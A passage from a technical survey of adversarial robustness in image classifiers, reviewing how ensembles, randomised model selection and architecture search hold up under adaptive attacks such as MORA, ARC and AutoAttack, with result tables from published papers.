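Mahmood and colleagues' transfer measurements suggest that a simpler attack would do better. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ViT-B-32 fooled ViT-L-16 in 75.5% of cases and BiT-M-R101x3 in 62.0%. An attack that achieved both rates would succeed on about 69% of images against an ensemble that picks between the two models, reducing robust accuracy to about 31% instead of 57%. The attacker would need a suitable public model but no access to the ensemble.

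The choice of substitute alone had a large effect. In a smaller test against only ViT-L-16, the attacker had a tenth of the training images. ViT-L-16 kept 92.4% accuracy when the substitute was a ViT-B-32 trained from scratch, but only 53.0% when the ViT-B-32 had been pretrained on the large collection. An unusual pairing of architectures makes a black-box attack harder mainly for an attacker who picks the wrong substitute.

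The third premise therefore holds only while the members' weights stay secret and the attacker has no good substitutes for them. When the attacker has the weights, the ensemble loses most of its accuracy.

### Why weak attacks flatter ensembles

Like SAGA with equal weights, an attack that easily defeats a single network can fail on an ensemble for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The difference in attack success then looks like a benefit of ensembling.

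A first reason is the way that averaging probabilities affects the gradient. Suppose there are two labels, let $s_i$ be member $i$'s raw score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one, and let $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$ be the probability it gives to the correct label. The gradient of the ensemble's loss is

$$\nabla_x \left[-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big)\right] = -\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla_x s_i.$$

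The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is close to zero when $p_i$ is close to 1, so a very confident member contributes almost nothing to the attack. Suppose two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.02 and 0.999. Their average is 0.51, so the ensemble is still right, and the attacker needs to lower the second member's probability. The factors are 0.0196 and 0.0010, so if the score gradients have equal length, the first member receives about 95% of the weight, although the attack has already fooled it.

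A second reason is that members' gradients can conflict. When members need opposite changes to a pixel, their contributions partly cancel, and the sign of the sum may flip from one step to the next. This slows the attack, so one with a fixed number of steps may stop before finding an adversarial example that exists. Training members to have different gradients makes this more likely, so a defence can appear to work because it has slowed the attack.

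In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) built an attack to deal with both problems. It ignores members it has already fooled and weights each of the others by how much a change in its margin would change the ensemble's margin. It also rescales the raw scores so that confidence does not shrink the gradient. They tested it on ensembles of copies of one small network, ResNet-20, trained in various ways to resist the same perturbations. Among these training methods, ADP makes the members' probabilities for the wrong labels differ, GAL pushes their gradients apart, and DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made against another.

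The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, when the ensembles average their members' probabilities. PGD used 500 steps in total, spread over five random starts. The last column shows results for the strongest version of MORA, which tries every wrong label in turn.

| Ensemble | Originally reported | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 29.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
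| ADP, 8 members | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| GAL, 3 members | 19.5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GAL, 8 members | 56.3 | 53.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 47.4 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 25.3 |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 55.6 |

A longer run of PGD was enough to remove most of ADP's apparent robustness. PGD revealed almost no weakness in the eight-member GAL ensemble, and even AutoAttack overestimated its accuracy by ten points. The accuracy of the eight-member DVERGE ensemble barely changed. Some ensembles of copies can therefore resist a strong attack on the whole ensemble when the budget is small, at least when they are trained to. But Yu and colleagues report that most of these ensembles had accuracy at or near zero with a budget of 0.02, which is still well below the usual 0.031.

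How an ensemble combines its outputs also affected how much PGD overestimated its robustness. With three DVERGE members, accuracy under PGD was 44.5% when the ensemble averaged probabilities and 38.0% when it summed raw scores, so averaging looked safer. Under MORA, accuracy was 25.3% with averaging and 36.8% with summing, which reversed the order. Summing raw scores avoids the fading gradients described above, so PGD's result was already close to MORA's in that case.

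Yu and colleagues also found that MORA can fool an eight-member ensemble while most of its members are still right. The same thing happened in the earlier cat example, where one confidently wrong member outweighed two correct ones. An attacker can therefore concentrate on the architectures in an averaged ensemble that are easiest to make confidently wrong, without having to fool them all.

### Claims that fell

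Ensemble defences have a poor record under attacks designed for them. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023), which itself proposes an ensemble defence, acknowledges that later attacks broke most earlier defences of this kind. Three cases show what went wrong.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines an ensemble in which each member has its own random group of labels and predicts whether the image's label is in that group. The ensemble then picks the label whose pattern of correct answers is closest to the members' answers. Its designers hoped that members with different tasks would not share adversarial examples, and they reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

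Another of their results showed that the attack must have been failing. The defence seemed to keep nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey square, and no classifier can reach that accuracy on identical images. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the code, which squeezed each score into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice, making the gradients numerically unstable. They removed those operations and used a different loss, and accuracy fell below 20%. When they aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong labels, from five random starting points, accuracy fell below 5%.

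They noticed similar signs in the original tests of ADP. At a budget of 0.02, its reported accuracy was 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of an adversarially trained network, and they considered this result unlikely. The attacks had taken only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the limit of its allowed change only if every step moved it in the same direction, which conflicting gradients make less likely.

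A later defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines predictions from several layers of one network. The network receives copies of the image at several resolutions, with random noise added. The combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the scores and then takes the third-highest score for each label instead of the average, so that one or two badly fooled layers cannot determine the result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked it at a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 test images, and each row with a plus sign adds to the attack in the row above.

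| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + examples made with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average while computing the attack. The resulting examples still fooled the real defence when tested with CrossMax in place. CrossMax had mostly hidden the useful gradient from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. AutoAttack, which many researchers treat as the standard test, did not reveal this because it computed its attack with CrossMax in place.

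Evaluations of attacks can also be wrong. In the first version of the report by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, a programming error let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look weaker than it was. They corrected the error and now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. Their final figures are approximate, because they come from 100 test images and have a standard deviation of two to three points between runs, but the gap between 62% and 11% is far larger than that uncertainty.

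This defence uses one network, and the error-correcting ensemble and ADP vary the training rather than the architecture, so none of these cases directly tests mixed designs. The same attack problems can still arise in mixed ensembles. An averaged ensemble of searched architectures has no CrossMax to remove, but its members can be overconfident and their gradients can conflict. Neither Devaguptapu and colleagues' ten-step PGD nor their AutoPGD was designed to handle these problems.

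Security software offers some evidence on mixed designs outside image classification. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested detectors of malware, network intrusions and spam on five datasets, with 15 attacks and 8 defences. Some of their ensembles combined neural networks with decision trees, which differ from each other more than any two cells in a search space do. Decision trees have no gradient to follow, so some of the attacks used only the detectors' outputs, and others combined perturbations computed on several models. Zhang and colleagues concluded that combining models does not guarantee more robustness than a single model, and that an attacker who adapts to a simple ensemble can easily defeat it.

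## Drawing a different set of architectures for each query

The defender can randomly choose which ensemble members will classify an image after it arrives. Even an attacker who has every member's weights must then commit to one altered image without knowing which members will classify it. *MTDeep* (2017) brought this idea to neural networks from computer security, where it is called moving-target defence. It picks one network at random for each image, and it leaves open how to build networks that do not share adversarial examples.

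### What a random draw can guarantee

Suppose a randomised ensemble uses member $f_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, whatever the image. Its expected accuracy on an image $x$ with label $y$, against an attacker who knows everything except the draw, is

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \, \mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x+\delta) = y\big].$$

If two members are equally likely to be drawn and an attacker can fool either one, but no perturbation within the budget fools both, the attacker has to pick one and succeeds half the time. Unequal probabilities help the attacker, who can target the more likely member. With $M$ equally likely members and no perturbation that fools more than one, the success rate falls to $1/M$.

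If one perturbation fools both members, the attack succeeds whichever member is drawn, so the random draw gives no protection. Such perturbations can exist even when attacks transfer poorly between the members. Mahmood and colleagues' defense chose at random between a transformer and a convolutional network, and the accuracies that their tuned attack left on CIFAR-10 imply that a single altered image fooled both in at least 48% of cases.

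The 50% guarantee also applies to only one query. An attacker who can submit the same altered image three times, and needs it to be misclassified only once, succeeds 87.5% of the time.

### Drawing one member or averaging them all

Averaging can protect better than drawing at random, even with the same members. Suppose two members have linear scores of 0.8 for the correct label, and their gradients are perpendicular and of length 1. Fooling one member takes a Euclidean change of 0.8. Fooling both takes a diagonal change of $0.8\sqrt{2} \approx 1.13$, as does making their average score negative.

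| Perturbation budget | Accuracy, random draw | Accuracy, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Between 0.8 and 1.13 | 50% | 100% |
| Above 1.13 | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the unharmed member's score outweighs the fooled member's. But picking one member at random does better when a fooled member is very confident. In the earlier example, one network's confident "dog" outweighed two correct answers of "cat". Picking one of those three networks at random would have been right two times in three.

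### The argument for randomising

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attack and defence as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to alter each image. The attacker gains from every error but incurs a small penalty $\lambda$ for every image altered. Pinot and colleagues prove that if neither side randomises, the game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of choices, one side could do better by changing its own. An attack pushes images just across the classifier's boundary, and the defender's best reply is to relabel the area where they land. The old attack is then no longer the best one.

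Their second theorem concerns mixtures. Take any classifier $h_1$, find the best attack on it, and let $h_2$ be the best classifier against that attack. Using $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise gives a lower worst-case risk than $h_1$ alone, as long as

$$\max(\lambda,\, 1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1.$$

This result depends on the attacker incurring a penalty $\lambda$ for altering an image. An image altered to fool only $h_2$ fools the mixture with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than $\lambda$, so the attacker does not alter it. The mixture can also lower the risk by at most $1-\alpha$, so the gain is always smaller than $\lambda$. Standard robustness tests impose no such penalty, and the guaranteed gain disappears as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The theorem also requires $h_2$ to be the exact best reply, which training can only approximate.

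In *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models*, Aung, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply game theory to adversarial training and note that even finding an equilibrium in which both sides randomise is difficult.

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method, boosted adversarial training (BAT). It adversarially trains one network, then trains a second on adversarial examples made against the first. For each query, the mixture randomly picks the first network with probability 0.8 or the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.031, they report 55% accuracy under attack for the mixture and 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

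### Why attacks on the expected loss miss

The standard way to attack a randomised defence is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over the defence's random choices. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used EOT to bypass a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as computationally impossible. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad and Karame, 2018) likewise found that randomising the input helped against attackers with limited knowledge but did not stop one with full knowledge.

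With only two networks, an attacker can compute the expected loss exactly, and Pinot and colleagues ran PGD on it. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that this attack can fail to find an adversarial perturbation even when one exists. For linear classifiers, the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so following it amounts to attacking a classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

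With a budget of 1, an attacker can fool either of the two linear members above by moving straight against its gradient, which lowers its score from 0.8 to −0.2. But the expected loss is highest on the diagonal, where both scores fall only to 0.09 and both members are still right. An attack that maximises expected loss therefore gives an accuracy of 100% when the true figure is 50%. Running it longer or from more starting points does not help, because it already maximises the expected loss, and the measurement needs the expected error rate to be maximised instead.

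Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, works on the members one at a time, starting with the most probable:

1. Estimate the distance and direction to the member's nearest decision boundary.
2. Add a step in that direction to the current perturbation, large enough to fool this member if the budget allows, and scale the result to fit the budget.
3. Keep the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

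For linear classifiers with two labels, ARC provably finds an adversarial perturbation if one exists and every member classifies the image correctly, though not necessarily the most damaging perturbation. For neural networks, ARC repeats the procedure with linear approximations and has no such guarantee.

They trained BAT mixtures of two networks with the same architecture and attacked them on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

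| Architecture | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture, expected-loss PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

Under ARC, every mixture is less robust than the single network it was meant to improve. Ten random restarts of expected-loss PGD slightly raised the ResNet-20 mixture's apparent accuracy, to 63.0%, as the linear example would suggest. When the first network was drawn with a probability of at least 0.8, attacking it alone worked better than attacking the expected loss.

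A short calculation shows that 61.1% was impossible. The second ResNet-20 has 0.0% robust accuracy, so the attacker can always fool it. Let $r$ be the first network's robust accuracy and $\alpha \ge \tfrac12$ its probability. On images where the first network withstands attack, the attacker fools the second, which leaves an accuracy of $\alpha$. On the others, the attacker fools the first, which leaves at most $1-\alpha$. The mixture's robust accuracy is therefore at most

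$$\alpha r + (1-\alpha)(1-r).$$

With $r = 0.457$ and Dbouk and Shanbhag's probability of about 0.9, the limit is 46.5%, and no choice of probabilities raises it above 50%. If Pinot and colleagues' second network was equally fragile, the same formula gives about 45% for their mixture, well below the 55% they reported.

### When members are trained in other ways

BAT is easy to attack because its second member has no robustness of its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag also drew at random from three copies of ResNet-20 trained with DVERGE. Each member resisted about 87% of the attacks made on the others. At a budget of 8/255, the random draw kept 43.4% accuracy under expected-loss PGD but only 14.9% under ARC. If no perturbation had fooled more than one member at a time, accuracy would have stayed at about 67%, ignoring mistakes on unperturbed images. Most images must therefore have had perturbations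 that fooled two or all three members, even though few attacks transferred between members.

The ensemble whose robustness held up best consisted of eight ResNet-20 networks, each adversarially trained on its own from a different random start. ARC and expected-loss PGD gave similar results on it, and robustness rose with the number of members, but all eight together were less than three percentage points more robust than a single network. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions under which randomising helps and a way to find the best sampling probabilities. Its training method, BARRE, matches the robustness of adversarial training with a fraction of the computation, but does not provide the large gain in robustness claimed for BAT.

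All these mixtures use copies of one architecture. *Exploring the Back Alleys* (2019) switched at random between a ResNet-18 and one or two stochastic networks of a different kind, and attacks succeeded less often. But its attacks used the mean of the members' gradients, so the lower success rate may be partly due to the flaw that Dbouk and Shanbhag found.

### The dynamic defence framework

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, randomise more than which network answers. They assembled a collection of 17 CIFAR-10 designs, including DenseNets, ResNets, VGG networks and AlexNet. They also made smoothed versions, trained on images with random Gaussian noise added, at several noise levels. For each query, their defence does the following:

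1. Choose how many networks to use: one, two or three.
2. Choose that many architectures at random.
3. Choose a noise level for each.
4. Combine the networks' predictions.

This method combines the two kinds of ensemble, since it draws a different set of members for each query and averages them. Qin and colleagues draw only a few members at a time because averaging many makes successive draws alike, so an attack on one draw transfers to the next. The defence weakened when they used six to eight networks per query.

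They tested five attackers with different knowledge.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | The whole collection, and the current draw at every step | Follows a new draw's gradient at each step |
| B | The whole collection, but learns the draw only now and then | Follows the gradient of one fixed draw |
| C | Half the collection | Imitates the random draws |
| D | Half the collection | Attacks its networks as a fixed ensemble |
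| E | Only the output probabilities | Estimates gradients from repeated queries |

The defence was compared with a fixed ensemble of smoothed networks by plotting how often attacks succeeded as the perturbations grew. Against attackers A to D, when any wrong label counted as a success, the best attack on the defence did not easily outperform an ordinary white-box attack on the fixed ensemble. When the attacker needed a particular wrong label, the defence was clearly better only at small perturbations. Against attacker E, the defence was no better than the fixed ensemble when any wrong label counted.

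Attacker D, with half the collection, did about as well as attacker A, which was meant to be the most capable, and did better when both used PGD. A could have used D's method with twice as many networks, so the tests did not include the best attack available to someone with A's knowledge. No attacker averaged the gradient over many draws at each step. A came closest, with one draw per step for 20 steps.

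In the control experiment most relevant to mixed designs, Qin and colleagues replaced the collection with versions of a single architecture, a wide residual network, that differed in noise level and training method. The random ensemble became more vulnerable, and under attacks aimed at a particular label it was more vulnerable than a fixed ensemble. Varying the architecture clearly helped against attacker A, although part of the benefit may come from conflicting gradients that slow A's 20-step attack, as they can in a fixed ensemble.

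### Searching for architectures that share fewer weaknesses

A defence that draws networks at random for each query needs networks that are hard to fool with the same adversarial example, and architecture search could look for them directly. *Strategies to architect AI Safety* (2019) proposed using a search to design a set of convolutional networks between which adversarial examples transfer as little as possible.

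Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*, built a search with a similar aim, though for one network at a time. It looks for architectures that resist adversarial examples made on a fixed reference network, a ResNet-34. Each candidate trains with an extra loss term, the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the reference network's:

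$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \,\cos\!\big(\nabla_x \ell_{\text{candidate}},\; \nabla_x \ell_{\text{reference}}\big).$$

Training therefore pushes the two gradients apart. The search keeps four or five candidates and runs for 50 generations:

1. Mutate each candidate several times to make two children, for instance by adding a convolution, removing a pooling layer or joining two earlier blocks.
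2. Train the children with the loss above.
3. Score each child by its accuracy on ordinary images or on the reference network's adversarial examples, whichever is lower.
4. Compare each child with the candidate whose mix of block types is closest to its own, and replace that candidate if the child scores higher.

Comparing each child only with its closest relative helps keep the population varied. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the network named in each row.

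| Attacked network | ResNet-34, ordinary training | ResNet-34, extra loss | Evolved design, extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (reference) | 23.1 | 42.9 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 36.8 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| DenseNet | 36.7 | 48.4 | 53.9 |
| VGG | 43.0 | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| SqueezeNet | 44.2 | 52.5 | 55.1 |

The extra loss raised accuracy against the reference network's examples by 19.8 points, and the evolved architecture added another 11.2. The architecture added 2.6 to 6.6 points against examples from the other networks. It was also slightly more accurate than the reference on unaltered images.

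These gains probably overstate what the architecture contributes. The search appears to have scored candidates on altered versions of the test images, the same ones used for the final results. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training images, the architecture's advantage nearly disappeared, with the evolved design reaching 63.2% and the reference design with the same loss reaching 63.1%. Operiano and colleagues also measured only transfer and did not look for perturbations that fool both the evolved network and the reference, which a random draw between the two would have to withstand.

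### Forty subnetworks from four designs

*Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether mixing architectures improves a random defence. It extends a method from *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021), which found robust subnetworks inside large networks with random, untrained weights. The method uses adversarial training to choose which weights to keep and sets the rest to zero, without changing the values of those it keeps. The 2021 paper's defence, R2S, switches at random between subnetworks that keep different fractions of the same network's weights.

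Peng and colleagues took ten subnetworks from each of four designs (ResNet18, ResNet34, WideResNet32 and WideResNet38). Each subnetwork keeps between 7% and 70% of the weights. The forty subnetworks are each 77% to 83% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and 45% to 50% accurate when attacked directly using PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

For each query, the defence randomly selects which of the four designs to include. It takes one subnetwork from each included design with 65% probability, or two with 35% probability, and combines all their outputs, so a query can use up to eight subnetworks.

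The attacker knows all forty and runs 20 PGD steps using their average gradient. The table compares the mixed defence with R2S, which uses one design, and with ordinary adversarially trained ("dense") networks.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet18 | 81.73% | 51.2% |
| Dense WideResNet32 | 85.93% | 52.3% |
| R2S, ResNet18 | 78.06% | 57.6% |
| R2S, WideResNet32 | 82.34% | 64.7% |
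| Mixed, four designs | 87.01% | 67.72% |

The mixed defence beats the two single-design versions of R2S by 3.0 and 10.1 percentage points. Those two versions therefore differ by 7.1 points, more than twice what mixing gains over the better one. Peng and colleagues did not test R2S on WideResNet38, whose subnetworks are individually the most robust, so the lead over the best single design could be smaller than 3.0 points.

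Their transfer measurements also suggest that most of the accuracy gain comes from varying the fraction of weights kept. ResNet18 subnetworks keep about 46% accuracy when attacked directly. Their accuracy is 65.5% to 69.9% against examples made on ResNet18 subnetworks that keep a different fraction of the weights, 66.5% to 73.6% against examples from ResNet34 subnetworks, and 66.9% to 70.9% against examples from WideResNet38 subnetworks. Changing the fraction therefore gains about 20 points, and changing the design as well adds one to four. Changing the design mattered more for WideResNet32 subnetworks, adding 5.7 to 9.3 points when the examples came from ResNet34 and 2.0 to 5.9 when they came from WideResNet38.

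Even the 3.0-point lead may not come from mixing designs, because R2S uses one subnetwork per query while the mixed defence usually combines several. Combining them helps on ordinary images, where the mixed defence is 87.0% accurate although none of its members exceeds 83.1%. A fair control would draw and combine the same number of subnetworks from WideResNet32 alone.

### Is 20-step PGD strong enough?

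Tests of R2S in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* suggest that it is not. They used six subnetworks of each design, again with a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Dense ResNet18 | R2S, ResNet18 | Dense WideResNet32 | R2S, WideResNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, on one network | 50.2 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 67.6 |
| PGD on the average of all gradients | – | 57.6 | – | 65.0 |
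| PGD on the average of all predictions | – | 59.1 | – | 62.1 |
| AutoAttack | 46.4 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 56.1 |

For WideResNet32, attacking the averaged predictions instead of the averaged gradients lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, about as much as the mixed defence's entire lead. AutoAttack lowered it by another six points, even though the attacker in that test picked a subnetwork at random without knowing which one the defence would use. Switching from PGD on one network to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about 12 points for the random defences but only three or four for the dense networks, so 20-step PGD overstates robustness more for random defences than for dense networks.

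Peng and colleagues ran neither AutoAttack nor ARC on the mixed defence. Its 67.72% is 18 points above the average for the individual members of its most robust design, whereas Dbouk and Shanbhag's eight separately trained networks gained less than three points under a suitable attack. The two experiments used different networks and measures of perturbation size, but the gap is wide enough that a stronger attack would probably remove much of the reported gain. The three-point lead from mixing designs is too small to show that mixing would still help under such an attack.

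## Training for robustness, and one network at the same cost

The fourth premise is that an architecture ensemble gains more than other uses of the same compute would. An ensemble of $M$ equal members takes about $M$ times as much compute to train and run as one member, so a fair comparison is with one network $M$ times as large and with $M$ copies of a single design, all with adversarial training.

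### What one searched network achieves

*When NAS Meets Robustness*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues, was an early paper on searching for architectures that become robust under adversarial training. Their supernet offered three operations: a 3×3 convolution, the identity and "zero". At each training step, they drew one candidate, attacked it with seven steps of PGD and updated its weights on the resulting images. They then sampled 1,000 candidates, trained each for three more passes through the data and attacked it. The average accuracy under attack was 50.3%, and cells that used more of their possible connections were more robust.

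The best network Guo and colleagues built from these findings, RobNet-free, kept 52.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, with 5.5 million weights. A WideResNet-28-10, a standard hand-designed network with 36.5 million weights, kept 46.9% after the same training. Size alone helped much less. Enlarging another of their designs from 6.9 to 33.4 million weights raised its robust accuracy only from 49.2% to 50.3%.

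Accuracy figures are lower under AutoAttack. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) compared nine searched architectures after identical adversarial training with seven-step PGD. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, RobNet-free kept 48.6% accuracy and the paper's own design, ARNAS, kept 52.7%.

ARNAS departs from DARTS in two ways. It uses one kind of normal cell in the first two thirds of the network and another in the last third, and its search lowers the ordinary and the adversarial loss together. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the architecture's mixing weights, each step follows the shortest vector that lies between them:

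$$\min_{0 \le \gamma \le 1} \; \lVert \gamma g_1 + (1-\gamma) g_2 \rVert^2.$$

With $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 2)$, the solution is $\gamma = 0.8$ and the vector is $(0.8, 0.4)$. A small step against this vector lowers both losses at the same rate. A step against the plain sum, $(1, 2)$, would lower the second loss four times as fast as the first.

Ou and colleagues kept the number of weights close to that of earlier designs, at 4.5 million, but did not keep the amount of computation close. The table lists all nine searched networks in order of operations per image.

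| Network | Operations per image (millions) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DSRNA | 336 | 44.9% |
| DARTS | 547 | 46.8% |
| PDARTS | 551 | 48.5% |
| RACL | 569 | 48.6% |
| AdvRush | 669 | 49.3% |
| NADAR | 700 | 50.4% |
| ABanditNAS | 794 | 16.0% |
| RobNet-free | 800 | 48.6% |
| ARNAS | 1,270 | 52.7% |

Apart from ABanditNAS and RobNet-free, the networks that use more computation are also more robust. ARNAS uses 2.3 times as many operations as DARTS, so some of its 5.9-point lead may come from computation rather than a better search. ABanditNAS is another example of how results under weak attacks can mislead, since it had the highest accuracy of all under FGSM, at 81.3%.

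Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, adversarially trained all 6,466 distinct architectures in the NAS-Bench-201 space, so the best one is known. The architectures are similar in size, and each was trained three times on each of three image collections, which took about 107,000 GPU hours in total. On CIFAR-10 the most robust architecture kept 48.2% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. A random search that looked up 150 architectures found one with about 47% on average, and the best search method they tried reached 48.1%, a gain of about one percentage point.

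Wu and colleagues also compared their benchmark results with those of the same architectures after ordinary training. An architecture's PGD accuracy after ordinary training was a poor predictor of its PGD accuracy after adversarial training, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Its ordinary accuracy on unaltered images was an excellent predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The members that Shu and colleagues found to be more robust than DARTS had only ordinary training, so their advantage might not survive adversarial training.

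One of the newest searches, *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026), had that problem. It evolved networks without adversarial training and rewarded accuracy under FGSM. The search started from NSGA-Net, an earlier evolved design with 3.4 million weights, and ended with a network of 26.7 million. With ordinary training, the new network was more accurate than NSGA-Net under FGSM, but PGD reduced both networks' accuracy to almost zero. After adversarial training with seven-step PGD, the new network kept 34.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while NSGA-Net kept about 40%. (The abstract's figure of 40% for the new network excludes images it misclassified before the attack.) Valentim and colleagues suspect that the training settings suited the smaller network better. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the new network was more robust.

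Larger hand-designed networks do much better than any of these. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, lists 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 66.1% robust accuracy for one of them, a single WideResNet-70-16. The top-ranked model is also a single network, the larger WideResNet-94-16, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the record is higher than 66%.

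### Training an ensemble as one network

Adversarial training can also treat a whole ensemble as a single network. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) attacked the averaged output of their ensemble at every training step, then updated all the members to lower the ensemble's loss on both the original and the altered images. The members were all WideResNet-28-10 networks and differed only in their random initialization. Despite its name, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) trains only one network, using adversarial examples made against several others.

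Their experiment is the clearest test of the fourth premise because it includes a single wider network about the same size as the two-member ensemble. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under a 500-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Model | Relative size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks, ordinary training | 2 | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 1 | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarial training | about 2 | 47% |
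| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 2 | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 2 | 52% |

Widening the network added three points, and so did adding a second, separately trained network. Each change roughly doubles the number of weights. Training the two networks together added eight points. The comparison slightly favors the wider network, which has about 2.25 times as many weights as one member of the ensemble, because its layers are 1.5 times as wide and the number of weights in a convolution grows with the square of the width.

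Going from two members to four hardly helped, as both ensembles kept 52% to 53% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Grefenstette and colleagues then used several stronger attacks, which lowered the four-member ensemble's accuracy to 49.7%, while its best member, attacked alone, kept 43.9%. That 5.8-point gap is a poor measure of how much ensembling helps, because joint training never required any member to be accurate on its own. On unaltered images, the members were only 49% to 79% accurate individually but 87.6% accurate together.

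They did not report how the wider single network performed under the strongest attacks. Its five-point deficit could shrink under those attacks, because plain PGD is more likely to overestimate the robustness of an ensemble than that of a single network, as the earlier attacks on averaged ensembles showed.

### Training terms that push members apart

A second approach adds a term to the training loss so that the members do not share weaknesses. The four best-known methods penalise different things:

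- ADP, which comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), penalises members for ranking the wrong labels alike. If two members both give "cat" a probability of 0.8 and both put the rest on "dog", a push towards "dog" will probably fool both. ADP rewards one of them for putting the rest on "truck".
- GAL penalises the cosine between the members' loss gradients.
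- TRS penalises aligned gradients too, and also losses that change sharply near an image.
- DVERGE penalises a member for misclassifying images that expose another member's weaknesses.

DVERGE takes two unrelated training images, say a cat $x_s$ and a truck $x_t$. It alters the cat slightly until some layer $l$ of member $i$ responds to it much as it responds to the truck:

$$x' = \arg\min_z \; \lVert f_i^l(z) - f_i^l(x_t) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - x_s \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_d.$$

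The result still looks like a cat to a person, but it contains the faint patterns that member $i$ classifies as a truck. DVERGE then trains the other members to label it "cat", so they learn not to rely on those patterns.

Most such ensembles fail under Yu and colleagues' attacks at a budget of 0.02 unless they also have adversarial training. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared methods for training ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks at a budget of 0.031, including their own, Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training (CEAT).

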